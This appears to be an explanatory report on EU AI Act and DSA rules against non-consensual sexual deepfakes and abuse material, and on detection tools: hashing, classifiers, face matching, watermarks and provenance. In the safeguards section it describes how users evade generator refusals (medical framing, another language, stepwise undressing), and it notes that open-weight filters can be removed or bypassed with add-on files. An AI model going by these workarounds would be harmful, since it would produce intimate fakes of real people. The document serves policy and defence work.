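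One ban covers realistic images, videos, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation itself. A woman who publishes nude photographs of herself does not, by doing so, agree to let others generate new ones.

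The other ban covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it. It applies even without an identifiable victim or a lack of consent. An exception applies where national law recognises a "without right" defence, for example for police investigations. Recital 13 extends the exception to companies that test whether their own systems comply, which matters because a company can hardly show that a safeguard works without trying to defeat it.

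The legislature kept the ban on intimate images narrow. A negotiating note from the Council of the European Union (2026) records that the institutions wanted to avoid banning harmless systems. Recital 12 excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies, nudes that show no identifiable person, and partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts are covered. The ban would therefore not cover a tool that puts a colleague in a bikini without asking her, even if the picture humiliates her. It would also not cover a tool that only sharpens an existing intimate photograph, because paragraph 1b excludes changes that neither expose more of the body nor alter the sexual activity shown.

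### When supplying a system is illegal

A company may not supply a system whose intended purpose is to produce the banned material. This covers the app the classmate used. An app for making nudes of consenting adults can stay on the market, but under recital 12 it should have reliable means of collecting and proving the consent of the person shown, and the classmate could not have supplied that proof.

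A system with an innocent purpose is also illegal if three conditions are met together:

- its design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the banned output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome;
- users can obtain that output without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

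The regulation joins foreseeability and missing safeguards with the word "and", so missing safeguards are a ground for the ban only if the prohibited output is also foreseeable. A generator that cannot draw naked people because its developer kept nudity out of the training data is not illegal just because it lacks a filter. But *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) presents missing safeguards as a separate ground.

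Using a system is illegal only if a deployer uses it in order to produce the banned material. An illustrator who accidentally gets a nude of a real person from a badly protected generator has not broken the rule. The classmate has not broken it either, since private users are not deployers.

### What a general image generator has to do

Most generators that can edit photographs and draw naked bodies will meet the foreseeability condition. After Grok, no company can plausibly claim that it did not expect users to combine the two. The "reproducible" condition protects a provider whose generator produces such a picture once by chance, but not one whose users can obtain them regularly.

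Whether the system is legal then depends on the safeguards. Recital 12 lists cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and handling reports. A provider need not adopt them all. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The article itself is stricter and requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output. A recital can only help to interpret an article, so a provider that relied on merely having reduced the number of such pictures would be taking a risk.

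Providers must also expect users to try to get around the safeguards. A user whose request for nudity fails may describe a medical examination, ask in another language or have the system remove the clothing in small steps. These workarounds do not modify the system, so the provider has to account for them.

Repeated attempts make the task harder than a filter's success rate suggests. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a user can learn from each refusal and a filter that recognises the photograph may refuse it every time. Even so, a provider that reports only how many single requests its filter blocks has not shown that the banned output is hard to reproduce.

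After launch, the provider must still correct misuse that comes to its attention. If the accountant learned that a general-purpose image generator had made her picture and reported the classmate's prompt, the company would have to fix the weakness that the prompt exploited, not merely delete the file.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, alone supervises AI systems that belong to or are built into a very large platform or search engine. It also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its supervision covers both Grok on X and ChatGPT. Under recital 32, the first step in assessing systems on the very largest services is to examine the DSA's risk assessments, countermeasures and audits. X's failure to mention Grok in its risk reports could therefore matter under both the DSA and the AI Act, although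 the authorities must keep the combined fines proportionate. National authorities supervise most small undressing apps.

### Open-weight models

The Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from Articles 5 and 50. An open-source image generator that people can install and run must therefore have safeguards and mark its output.

The developer's duties are less clear if it publishes only the model's weights. Articles 5 and 50 regulate AI systems, and a model without an interface or other components may not be one. The Commission accepts this reading for Article 50 and only encourages developers of such models to build in marking. If the same reasoning applies to Article 5, responsibility passes to whoever turns the weights into a usable product.

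Before release, a developer that is responsible can remove nude images from the training data and train the model to refuse. It can do very little afterwards, because it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Under Recital 12, corrective measures must therefore be reasonable in view of how the developer released the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example. A corrected version and a warning might be enough.

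The hardest question is what counts as a significant technical modification. Retraining a model on thousands of pornographic images probably does, and the developer of the original model would then not be to blame. Deleting one line of code to switch off a safety filter probably does not, so a filter that anyone can remove so easily is a weak defence. Many cases fall in between, such as adding a small file that someone else has trained to make the model draw nudes.

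The person who publishes such a file may also escape the Act's rules on supply, which apply to commercial activity, including free products, but not necessarily to a hobbyist who shares a file online. As a result, the Act applies more easily to the company that made the original model than to the person who adapted it for abuse.

The rules apply to the people involved in making and spreading a deepfake as follows:

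| | Machine-readable mark | Visible label | Bans in Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of an undressing app | Required | Only for its own deepfakes | Illegal to supply without proof of consent |
| Company behind a general generator | Required | Only for its own deepfakes | Illegal to supply if the output is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate |
| Developer who publishes only weights | Encouraged | Only for its own deepfakes | Unclear |
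| Company that uses a generator for adverts | Not its duty | Required for deepfakes | Illegal to use for banned material |
| Private user, such as the classmate | Not his duty | Not required | Do not apply to him |
| Image forum | Encouraged to preserve marks | Encouraged | Do not apply to hosting |

### Does this mean monitoring every prompt?

A company that runs a generator on its own servers and filters prompts examines every request. This is monitoring in the everyday sense, and the ban on supplying a system without safeguards gives providers a strong reason to do it. The ban probably still falls outside Article 8 DSA, like other rules on what a company's own generator may produce.

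Repeated attempts at misuse could lead providers to monitor users more closely. To notice that one account has tried forty versions of the same request, a company must keep the requests and link them to a user. Recital 12 mentions detecting abuse and suggests that providers that keep control of their systems could track and report misuse, though they must comply fully with EU privacy and data protection law. The legislature thus foresaw some surveillance of users but did not require it.

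A provider can often comply without keeping such records. Whenever a user supplies a photograph of a person, the system can check the finished picture for nudity, discard it if it finds any, and store nothing. A provider can also train a model that does not draw naked people. The platforms in *Poland v Parliament and Council* lacked such alternatives. This difference is the best argument that the ban does not impose general monitoring of prompts.

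These alternatives block some lawful images. A couple who both want an erotic portrait would be refused, as would a surgeon who wants to show a patient the likely result of an operation, unless they used a specialised service that verifies consent. The legislature called the interference with free expression proportionate in recital 14, citing the narrow definition and the word "reasonable". The Court has not yet ruled on this, but it would probably be more lenient than in *Scarlet*, since a refusal restricts users less than a blocked transfer.

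Article 2(5) of the AI Act would leave the ban on general monitoring in Article 8 of the DSA applicable to an order to search old chats. If the AI Office suspected a provider of tolerating abuse, the provider might offer to scan all its users' stored conversations, and the Office could make that offer binding. This would raise the same doubts as binding commitments under the DSA.

### Copyright and the general-purpose AI code

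The Act relies on a voluntary commitment, not a ban, to limit output that infringes copyright. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission, for companies that develop general-purpose models. In its copyright chapter, signatories commit to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against output that reproduces protected training material in an infringing way. They also commit to forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn against them in the documentation. Such a safeguard can compare answers with known works, as in the Munich dispute over song lyrics, so it does not have to judge new content. In the summer of 2025 xAI, the company behind Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security and so did not make these commitments. Like the marking code, the general-purpose code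 creates no presumption that a signatory complies with the Act.

### Would existing law have been enough?

Critics of the new bans can argue that the EU already had the laws it needed but failed to enforce them. Digitally undressing someone in a photograph processes their sensitive data without consent, which the GDPR generally forbids. The DSA required X to assess the risks of Grok. Criminal law already covered child abuse material, and a 2024 directive on violence against women gives Member States until June 2027 to criminalise publishing manipulated sexual images. Vergnolle's question about Grok, whether to write new rules or enforce the old ones, also applies to these bans.

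The objection is strongest for child abuse material, which was always clearly illegal, and weaker for the tools themselves. Most of the older rules apply to the person who makes or publishes a picture, or to the platform that spreads it. To punish an app's operator as an accomplice, a prosecutor usually has to prove that the operator knew what users were doing and meant to help them. A data protection authority has to establish who the controller was, and the operator will say it was the user. Under Article 5, an authority can test the app, show that it undresses people and prohibit it, without needing a victim or proof of intent. The accountant could file a complaint about any such app, even if she never learned which one the classmate had used.

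The bans alone cannot stop anonymous operators abroad, who are as likely to ignore the AI Act as the criminal law. But the Act gives authorities the powers that EU law provides against dangerous products. If an operator does not respond and nothing else would effectively remove a serious risk, a national authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the operator's website. Because the order names a particular website, access providers can carry it out without examining anyone's pictures.

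## Finding illegal files: matching, classifiers and their errors

Nobody has reported the address of the accountant's picture, so the image forum can find it only with software that examines uploads. It can compare each upload with files that somebody has already identified, or estimate from the upload alone what it shows and whether AI made it. Comparison makes few wrong matches but finds only copies of those files. Estimation can find new pictures, but on a large service most of the files it flags may be lawful.

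### How software matches copies

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash such as MD5, a short code that software computes from a file's exact data. Identical files have the same code, but saving a picture in another format changes the code completely. A perceptual hash avoids this problem because it reflects how the picture looks. One widely used version is PDQ, which Facebook released as open source in 2019. The software computes it in four steps:

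1. It converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes most differences in colour, size and format.
2. It describes the small picture as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad changes between light and dark areas to fine detail. Mathematicians call this a discrete cosine transform.
3. It keeps the values for 256 of the broadest patterns and finds their median, the value in the middle.
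4. It writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which the 256 digits of their hashes differ. This count, called the Hamming distance, is zero or close to it for two copies of the same picture. It is about 128 for two unrelated pictures, because they agree at about half the positions by chance. The platform chooses the largest distance that still counts as a match. The documentation of one PDQ program on the software site pkg.go.dev recommends 31 and advises discarding the hashes of pictures with too little detail.

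At a threshold of 31, accidental matches should be extremely rare. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr photographs. On average, the two PDQ hashes in a pair differed at exactly half their positions, with a standard deviation of about eight, so the threshold lies almost twelve standard deviations below the average. The closest pair differed at only ten positions, probably because the collection contained nearly identical photographs. The main risk is therefore pictures that look alike, such as two shots of the same scene taken a second apart.

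Altered copies are harder to match. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested PDQ for the Australian Federal Police on 225,887 abuse images from ten investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96 per cent of the images still matched their originals at a threshold of 30. When a large opaque logo covered one corner, PDQ missed just over half. McKeown and Buchanan found that PDQ coped well with compression and resizing but poorly with mirrored, bordered or cropped pictures. A platform can compute extra hashes for mirrored and rotated versions, but this slows the search. Dalins and colleagues also found that the platform would need a looser threshold to benefit from these hashes, which means more wrong matches. An order to block near-copies of the accountant's picture would therefore work less well than its wording suggests.

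Matching takes little computing power. On a laptop, PDQ took about 0.08 seconds per file in most cases, so one machine could process 500,000 uploads one after another in about eleven hours.

Much less public evidence exists on PhotoDNA, the older Microsoft tool that is usually chosen to detect child abuse images. McKeown and Buchanan could not test it because Microsoft controls access to it. The secrecy may make the tool harder to defeat, but it also prevents outsiders from checking its error rate.

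### Shared lists of hashes

A hash is useful only if the platform has something to compare it with. Organisations such as the IWF and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children keep lists of hashes of verified child abuse material. The IWF also offers smaller platforms a matching tool. According to the IWF's *Image Intercept*, the tool compared 12,607,541 images and videos with the charity's list in 2025 and found 16,339 confirmed matches, about one file in 770. This rate does not apply to the internet as a whole, since it depends on which companies used the tool.

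Companies can use each other's hash lists only if they compute hashes in the same way, because a PDQ hash and a PhotoDNA hash of the same picture cannot be matched. According to *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*, by the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child abuse, two American organisations had to recompute the hashes of more than 220,000 known abuse videos before Google and Meta could use them in their systems.

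For non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of adults, the main hash list is StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs and developed with Meta. Its *FAQ* explains that a person selects an intimate picture on her own device, which computes the hash and sends only that to StopNCII. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which compare it with uploads and review any match against their own rules. She must be the person shown, have been at least 18 in the picture and hold a copy of it. The picture can be a deepfake. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reported two million protected images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and more than 785,000 cases. These figures count submissions, so they do not show how many uploads the platforms blocked.

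If the accountant saved the picture from the forum, she could submit its hash, and participating services could recognise the file when somebody posted it again. The forum could do so only if it took part, and the system doesn't cover encrypted messages. StopNCII matches videos less reliably than photographs because it uses MD5 for videos instead of PDQ or PhotoDNA, so a video saved again at a lower quality no longer matches.

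Nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures. This protects victims, but the charity cannot check whether a hash comes from an intimate image. A politician could submit the hash of an embarrassing but lawful photograph, and the platforms would find out only when a match led them to look at it. For the same reason, a platform cannot tell whether the person who submitted a hash is the person shown.

Even so, a submission includes a statement that the person shown did not agree to publication, which no software can determine from the picture. This makes it much more useful than a copy of the file alone. But the statement is only a private person's claim, whereas the host in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* had to act on content that a court had examined. A law that made platforms delete every StopNCII match without review would therefore be harder to defend than one limited to verified lists.

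### Why new images escape

If the classmate makes a second fake from a different holiday photograph, the pose, background and light will be different. Its hash will therefore be about as far from the first fake's hash as any other picture's would be. The accountant would have to find, save and submit the second fake too.

The IWF found more AI-generated images of child abuse in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Platforms look for new files with classifiers, which are programs that learn from thousands of labelled examples. A classifier gives each new file a score, such as 0.8 for "probably nude", and the platform decides which score is high enough to act on.

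### Detecting AI-generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images are classifiers that look for traces left by the generator, such as pixel patterns that cameras do not produce. Their developers usually train them on images from one or a few generators and test them on images from others. In *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a detector called PGC scored 99.62 per cent on GenImage, a standard collection of laboratory images.

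Such scores overstate how well the detectors work. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) notes that the genuine and generated pictures in GenImage were compressed differently. A detector can therefore score well by learning to recognise compression. To prevent this, the researchers compressed all generated pictures in the same way before testing. Social networks also compress and resize what users post, which weakens the traces that detectors rely on.

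*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. The researchers searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts and collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated publicly, most of them presented as photographs of real scenes. Human reviewers confirmed each case from evidence such as an admission by the creator or a comparison with the original. The researchers added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects and tested 24 systems on the images: ten conventional visual detectors, six multimodal models (AI models that process both pictures and text) specialised in detecting fakes, and eight general-purpose multimodal models.

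Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of synthetic images that a system recognises and the share of genuine photographs that it accepts. Random guessing gives 50 per cent.

| System | Synthetic images caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Specialised multimodal models, average | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
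| General-purpose multimodal models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Best single system, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

PGC, which had been nearly perfect on GenImage, scored 50.5 per cent, no better than guessing. For 222 of the 600 synthetic images, at least three quarters of the systems classified the image as genuine.

Small edits were the hardest to detect. In one case, somebody submitted a photograph as evidence of having cleared a fire hazard, after editing out two parked vehicles. Yu and colleagues had 20 edited pictures and their originals. For 17 of these pairs, most systems accepted both versions as genuine. The accountant's picture is also an edited photograph, so although the edit is much larger, the forum could not count on a detector to recognise it.

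The test probably overstates the difficulty for an ordinary platform. It contains images realistic enough to circulate as evidence, and the ten visual detectors used a fixed threshold that an operator could have adjusted. But the general-purpose models may have been trained on some of these fakes, which would have made the test too easy for them. None of the categories the researchers describe consists of sexual deepfakes.

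Newer detectors may do much better. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning* introduced a detector that scored between 95 and 98 per cent on several collections of images from the internet, where most competing detectors scored 46 to 75 per cent. It was trained on images from a single generator but also recognised images from others. Yu and colleagues did not test it, however, and it may do worse on the new images. One of their own detectors averaged 95 per cent on eight other collections, several of them from social networks, but fell to 60.6 per cent on the new images. A regulator should not base a duty on the newer detector's score until someone has tested that detector on images of this kind.

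### Video, audio and text

These figures cover still images only. In video, a detector can also look for flaws that appear between frames, such as a face whose outline flickers. But platforms compress video heavily, and examining every frame takes far more computing power than examining one picture. For speech, detectors look for sounds that a human voice would not make or pauses in unnatural places. A poor telephone line can hide those sounds and create similar pauses.

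AI-generated text is the hardest case because a detector has only the choice of words to analyze, such as how predictable each word is from the ones before it. A short post contains too few words for a reliable estimate, and a detector may mistake a person's formal or formulaic writing for a machine's. People can also disguise generated text by rewriting it in a few minutes, so platforms would have few reliable tools for meeting a duty to find AI-written posts.

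### Matching a face

A platform can also search for a particular person. YouTube offers creators a tool for this called likeness detection. According to YouTube's help page, an adult who manages a channel must supply a government identity document and a short video of their face to use the tool. The system then scans each new upload once for that face and shows the creator possible matches. The creator can request removal, and YouTube decides whether to grant it.

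Unlike a hash, a face match can find a video that nobody has seen before. But a match shows only that a face resembles the enrolled one, not that the video is illegal or even synthetic. YouTube warns that creators may see genuine clips of themselves and that the system misses some altered videos. It does not yet cover voices. In *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, YouTube says a match does not guarantee removal because it wants to preserve parody and satire, including when they target world leaders. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* criticises the company for disclosing too little about accuracy, false positives and removals, and considers the tool more useful for alerting people than for giving them a remedy.

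YouTube has to scan every face in a video, including children's, to find the people who enrolled. It discards the data on all other faces immediately and says it cannot identify anyone who has not signed up. Its legal basis is consent for enrolled creators and legitimate interests for everyone else. The second basis is sufficient only if scanning a stranger's face does not count as using biometric data to identify that person, because Article 9 GDPR has no exception for legitimate interests. YouTube can argue that it never learns who the stranger is, but a critic can reply that the software must still measure the face to rule out a match.

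Much about an order to block all sexual deepfakes of the accountant would depend on the same dispute. YouTube has shown that such a search is technically possible on a very large service, but it searches voluntarily and leaves the decision on each match to people. An order to block matches automatically would need much better evidence of accuracy than YouTube has published.

### Filters at the generator

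The company that runs an image generator can stop a fake before the user receives it by filtering requests and finished pictures. Each filter is also a classifier or behaves like one, and it can fail in two ways. The miss rate is the share of forbidden requests that succeed, and the over-blocking rate is the share of permitted requests that the filter refuses.

Suppose, for illustration, that a generator receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100,000 seek a nude of a real person. A filter that misses 5 per cent of these and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest would let through 5,000 fakes and refuse 99,000 innocent requests. Adding a second filter with the same error rates would reduce the fakes to 250 if the two made their mistakes independently, but it would raise the number of wrongful refusals to about 197,000. The two filters would probably fail on some of the same requests,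 so the gain would be smaller. Providers can therefore reduce misses by accepting more wrongful refusals, and an authority that assesses their safeguards needs to know both error rates.

The generator's task is nevertheless easier than the forum's, because it never has to guess whether AI made the picture.

### How rare illegal files distort the result

A filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how rare illegal files are as well as on its error rates. Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or 10,000, are illegal. A filter that catches 95 per cent of them flags 9,500 and misses 500. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 99,990,000 lawful files, that adds 999,900 wrong flags. Its precision is 9,500 divided by 1,009,400, or about 0.9 per cent, so more than 99 of every 100 flagged files are lawful.

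These inputs are illustrative too, since nobody knows the true share of illegal uploads, but the pattern holds for any large service where illegal files are rare. A filter that wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of lawful files still produces 9,999 wrong flags a day and a precision of about 49 per cent. To reach 95 per cent precision, the platform would have to limit wrong flags to 500 a day, or one for every 200,000 lawful files. The best system that Yu and colleagues tested flagged about one genuine photograph in 64.

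The same filter can be quite accurate in a section where illegal pictures are more common. If the forum has a section for nudes that receives 10,000 pictures a day, and 500 of them are illegal, a filter with the first set of error rates makes 475 correct flags and 95 wrong ones. Its precision is 83 per cent, although the software has not changed. This supports limiting a duty to the sections where abuse is concentrated rather than applying it to every upload.

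Suppose a forum receives 500,000 uploads a day and searches them for the accountant's face with software that wrongly matches one face in 10,000. If every upload showed one face, there would be 50 wrong matches a day, to catch a fake that may appear once a year. Searching only pictures that show nudity, say 2 per cent of uploads, would reduce this to one wrong match a day, which a moderator could check in seconds. But the number of wrong matches grows with the number of people protected, so 1,000 such orders would produce about 1,000 a day.

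### Meta's 95 per cent threshold

Companies rarely disclose where they set their thresholds, but in November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described one from internal Meta documents, in an article reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95 per cent or more. If the estimate was lower but still suggested fraud, Meta charged the advertiser more. This charge, described in the documents as a penalty bid, was meant to make suspicious adverts less competitive.

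The threshold implies a judgement about how bad a wrongful ban is compared with a missed fraudster. If the systems' estimates are accurate, 19 out of 20 advertisers with a score of exactly 95 per cent are fraudsters. A company that is indifferent between banning them and leaving them alone therefore considers one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. At a score of 90 per cent, the rule leaves nine fraudsters active for every honest business it spares.

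A high threshold is sensible when a mistake can ruin a small business, but Meta also earned money from the adverts it left up. According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, about $135 million. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave a selective picture, that this figure was not a hard limit, and that Meta had by then removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

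With sexual deepfakes, a platform earns little from any single picture and may be liable for leaving it up, so it would probably choose a lower threshold and delete more lawful pictures. In both cases the company weighs deleting lawful files against missing illegal ones mainly by what each mistake costs it. The EU legislature has never specified an acceptable rate for either mistake.

### The tools and the courts' conditions

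Under *Glawischnig-Piesczek* and *Poland v European Parliament and Council*, hosts do not have to assess legality independently. *Poland* also requires a filter to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. The entries in the comparison below are inferences, because no court has examined most of these tools.

| Tool | Does the host have to assess legality? | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
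| Matching against a list that a court or expert body has verified | No | Misses altered copies |
| Matching against StopNCII | Partly, when it reviews a match | Misses new pictures, and may act on a false submission |
| Detector of AI origin | Yes, entirely | Misses edits, flags genuine photographs |
| Face matching | Yes, unless a court has settled consent in advance | Flags genuine footage, satire and people who look alike |
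| Nudity classifier | Yes, for adults | Flags lawful nudes |
| Flat ban on nudes at the generator | No | Refuses consenting users |

Matching against a verified list fits the conditions best, because somebody has assessed the file before the software runs. Context can still cause errors. For example, a newspaper reporting on the case might publish a censored version of a known deepfake, and the hash would probably match if the censored part were small. Such errors should be rare enough for a complaint procedure to handle.

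Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would be a poor way to find illegal files. Suppose that 5 million of the 100 million daily uploads are AI-generated and that all 10,000 illegal files are among them. The detector would flag all 5 million, of which 99.8 per cent would be lawful. It would also miss every real intimate photograph published without consent. It is more suited to labelling AI-generated content, though a provenance mark in the file is better evidence than a guess from the pixels.

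Combining tools helps only somewhat. A system that flagged only pictures showing both nudity and an enrolled face would avoid most harmless uploads, but it would still flag a nude picture that an enrolled performer had posted of herself. Yu and colleagues also tried flagging an image whenever either of two detectors classified it as fake. Pairing a visual detector with a general-purpose model in this way beat the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 combinations, because the additional fakes it caught came with additional false alarms.

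### Do models that read context change this?

Unlike older classifiers, general-purpose multimodal models can read a caption, recognise a location and compare a picture with learned information about events. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly on the basis that the sign had survived the wildfire in question.

This ability depends heavily on the surrounding text. The researchers had 126 images both in the original post and cropped to the picture alone. Cropping lowered the share of fakes that the general-purpose models caught by an average of 12.8 percentage points. On twelve posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text making the claim, the share fell by almost 45 points. The models had improved mainly by using the evidence around the picture, and had not become much better at recognising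 synthetic pixels.

Context can help a model assess satire and posts about public figures. The model can detect that a post comes from a comedy account, or that a minister was abroad on the day of the alleged speech. If users commenting on a nude ask for more "undressed" pictures of the same woman, the model could also use those comments to refer the post to a moderator. An older nudity classifier would treat the post like any other nude.

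It helps the accountant much less. She has no public profile, so a model has no record to check the picture against, and the classmate posted it under her name as though she had published it herself. The classmate never asked for her consent, but a model cannot tell that from the picture. It may guess correctly from context that the post is abusive, but that guess is an automated form of what the Court of Justice called an independent assessment. The Court's reason for accepting software in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* would therefore no longer apply.

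A statute requiring the use of a system would be easier to justify as proportionate under the Charter if the system distinguished lawful from unlawful pictures as reliably as a trained moderator. No system in the present results comes close to this for private individuals.

### What human review would cost

Moderators can correct many of a filter's mistakes, but their labour costs money. If a moderator needs ten seconds for each flagged file, reviewing the 1,009,400 daily flags in the first example takes about 2,800 hours, or 350 eight-hour shifts. At an assumed labour cost of €25 an hour, that is about €26 million a year. The better filter produces 19,499 flags a day, which take about seven shifts to review and cost about €500,000 a year. A company with 100 million uploads a day could afford either.

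A moderator can see in ten seconds whether a picture shows a naked adult, but finding out whether she agreed takes longer. If the moderator has to contact the uploader and examine a reply, and this takes five minutes of work per file, even the better filter requires about 200 shifts a day. Many of the files are also disturbing, and reviewing them harms moderators. Dalins and colleagues named repeated exposure as a reason for using hashes, because another police officer has to look at each abuse image that software fails to recognise.

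*Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, would let companies vary the share of matches that people check. It suggests more review where hashes are unverified or where the company has set its threshold to catch as much as possible, and allows less where the matches are reliable and a delay would hurt the victim. It also recommends examining files that the software missed, such as those reported by users, because a company that examines only flagged files cannot learn its miss rate.

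That guidance concerns matching, where a flag usually means somebody has already identified the picture. If a platform applied the same reasoning to a classifier and hid every flagged file before reviewing it, it would spare victims some hours of exposure. With the first filter in the example, it would also hide 999,900 lawful files every day.

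## Provenance marks: reading the label at upload

A provenance mark records that AI made a picture, so a platform that finds one doesn't have to estimate this from the pixels, as a classifier does. Companies that mark their output, as Article 50 of the AI Act requires, attach signed metadata to the file, hide a watermark in the content, or do both. A platform can read these marks at upload without deciding what a picture shows or whether it is lawful. But it has to check every file to find the marked ones, so a legal duty to read marks might still breach the ban on general monitoring.

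### Signed metadata

Most signed metadata follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. AI companies, camera makers and photo-editing programs all use it. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the signed package a manifest. A manifest consists of assertions (statements about the file, such as which program made it), a claim that ties the assertions together, and the signature of whoever vouches for them.

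The signer uses a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the claim and that nobody has changed it since. The manifest also contains a cryptographic hash of the picture. Software that checks a manifest goes through these steps:

1. It verifies the signature and looks up the signer in a list of trusted ones.
2. It checks the time-stamp and whether the signer's certificate is still valid.
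3. It compares the assertions with the claim.
4. It computes the hash of the picture again and compares it with the recorded one.

The result of a provenance check requires no interpretation. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for programmers, gives an example in which the software reports that it found trusted C2PA data but did not detect a watermark. The report also lists the issuer of the data (OpenAI), the model that made the picture, and when it was made.

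A manifest may come from a camera, so its presence does not mean that AI was involved. The platform has to read the assertions to tell. The signature shows only who made the assertions, and a dishonest signer can sign false ones.

Platforms usually shrink and compress uploaded files before publishing them, and the new copy often lacks the metadata. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, explain that platforms do this to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. Copying the old manifest into the new file would not help, because its hash would no longer match the changed image data. The platform would have to read the manifest first and then sign a new one that refers to the original. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), screenshots and format changes can also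 destroy the metadata. The platform therefore has the best chance of reading the metadata at upload.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system, SynthID, had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July.

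SynthID consists of two neural networks. The encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder scores how likely a picture is to contain the mark. Google trains them so that the decoder can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones while the encoder's changes stay too small for people to notice. During training, software alters the pictures before the decoder receives them, so that the networks learn to keep the mark detectable after everyday changes such as compression. Google then sets the score above which a picture counts as marked, so that the decoder wrongly flags only a chosen share of unmarked pictures. Audio watermarks make similar small changes to the sound wave.

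A stronger mark is easier to detect but also more visible. Google's developers compared marked and unmarked copies side by side and aimed for a mark so faint that they could correctly say which was which only about half the time, as they would by guessing.

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with rival systems, setting each to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 1,000. They then altered the marked pictures in many ways and counted how many each system missed. On average, the version Google offers to partners missed the fewest. Google was testing its own product, mainly against ordinary changes. The researchers think no mark can be perfectly secure against deliberate removal, so they tried to make removal difficult and expensive.

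Even a low error rate produces many wrong labels on a large platform. Suppose 5 million of 100 million daily uploads are AI-generated and half of those carry a readable watermark. A decoder that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of genuine files would correctly label about 2.5 million files a day and wrongly label 95,000 genuine ones as AI-generated. About 96 per cent of the labels on marked and genuine files would be right, a far higher share than for a filter that looks for rare illegal files.

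### Watermarks in text

CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that text copied from a document and pasted elsewhere loses the file's metadata. A mark that survives copying therefore has to be in the choice of words.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes a simple way to watermark text. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding words determine which words are favoured, and the model is slightly more likely to choose them. Anyone who holds the key can later count the favoured words in the text.

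Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary each time. A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about half the time, by chance. If a text of T words contains f favoured ones, the z-score measures how far the count lies above chance, in standard deviations:

z = (f − T/2) / (√T / 2)

If 120 of 200 words are favoured, the count is 20 above the expected 100. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 2.8. The same share of favoured words, 60 per cent, is much weaker evidence in a short text than in a long one:

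| Words in the text | Favoured words | Expected by chance | z-score | Unmarked texts that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 25 | 1.4 | About 1 in 10 |
| 200 | 120 | 100 | 2.8 | About 1 in 350 |
| 400 | 240 | 200 | 4.0 | About 1 in 25,000 |

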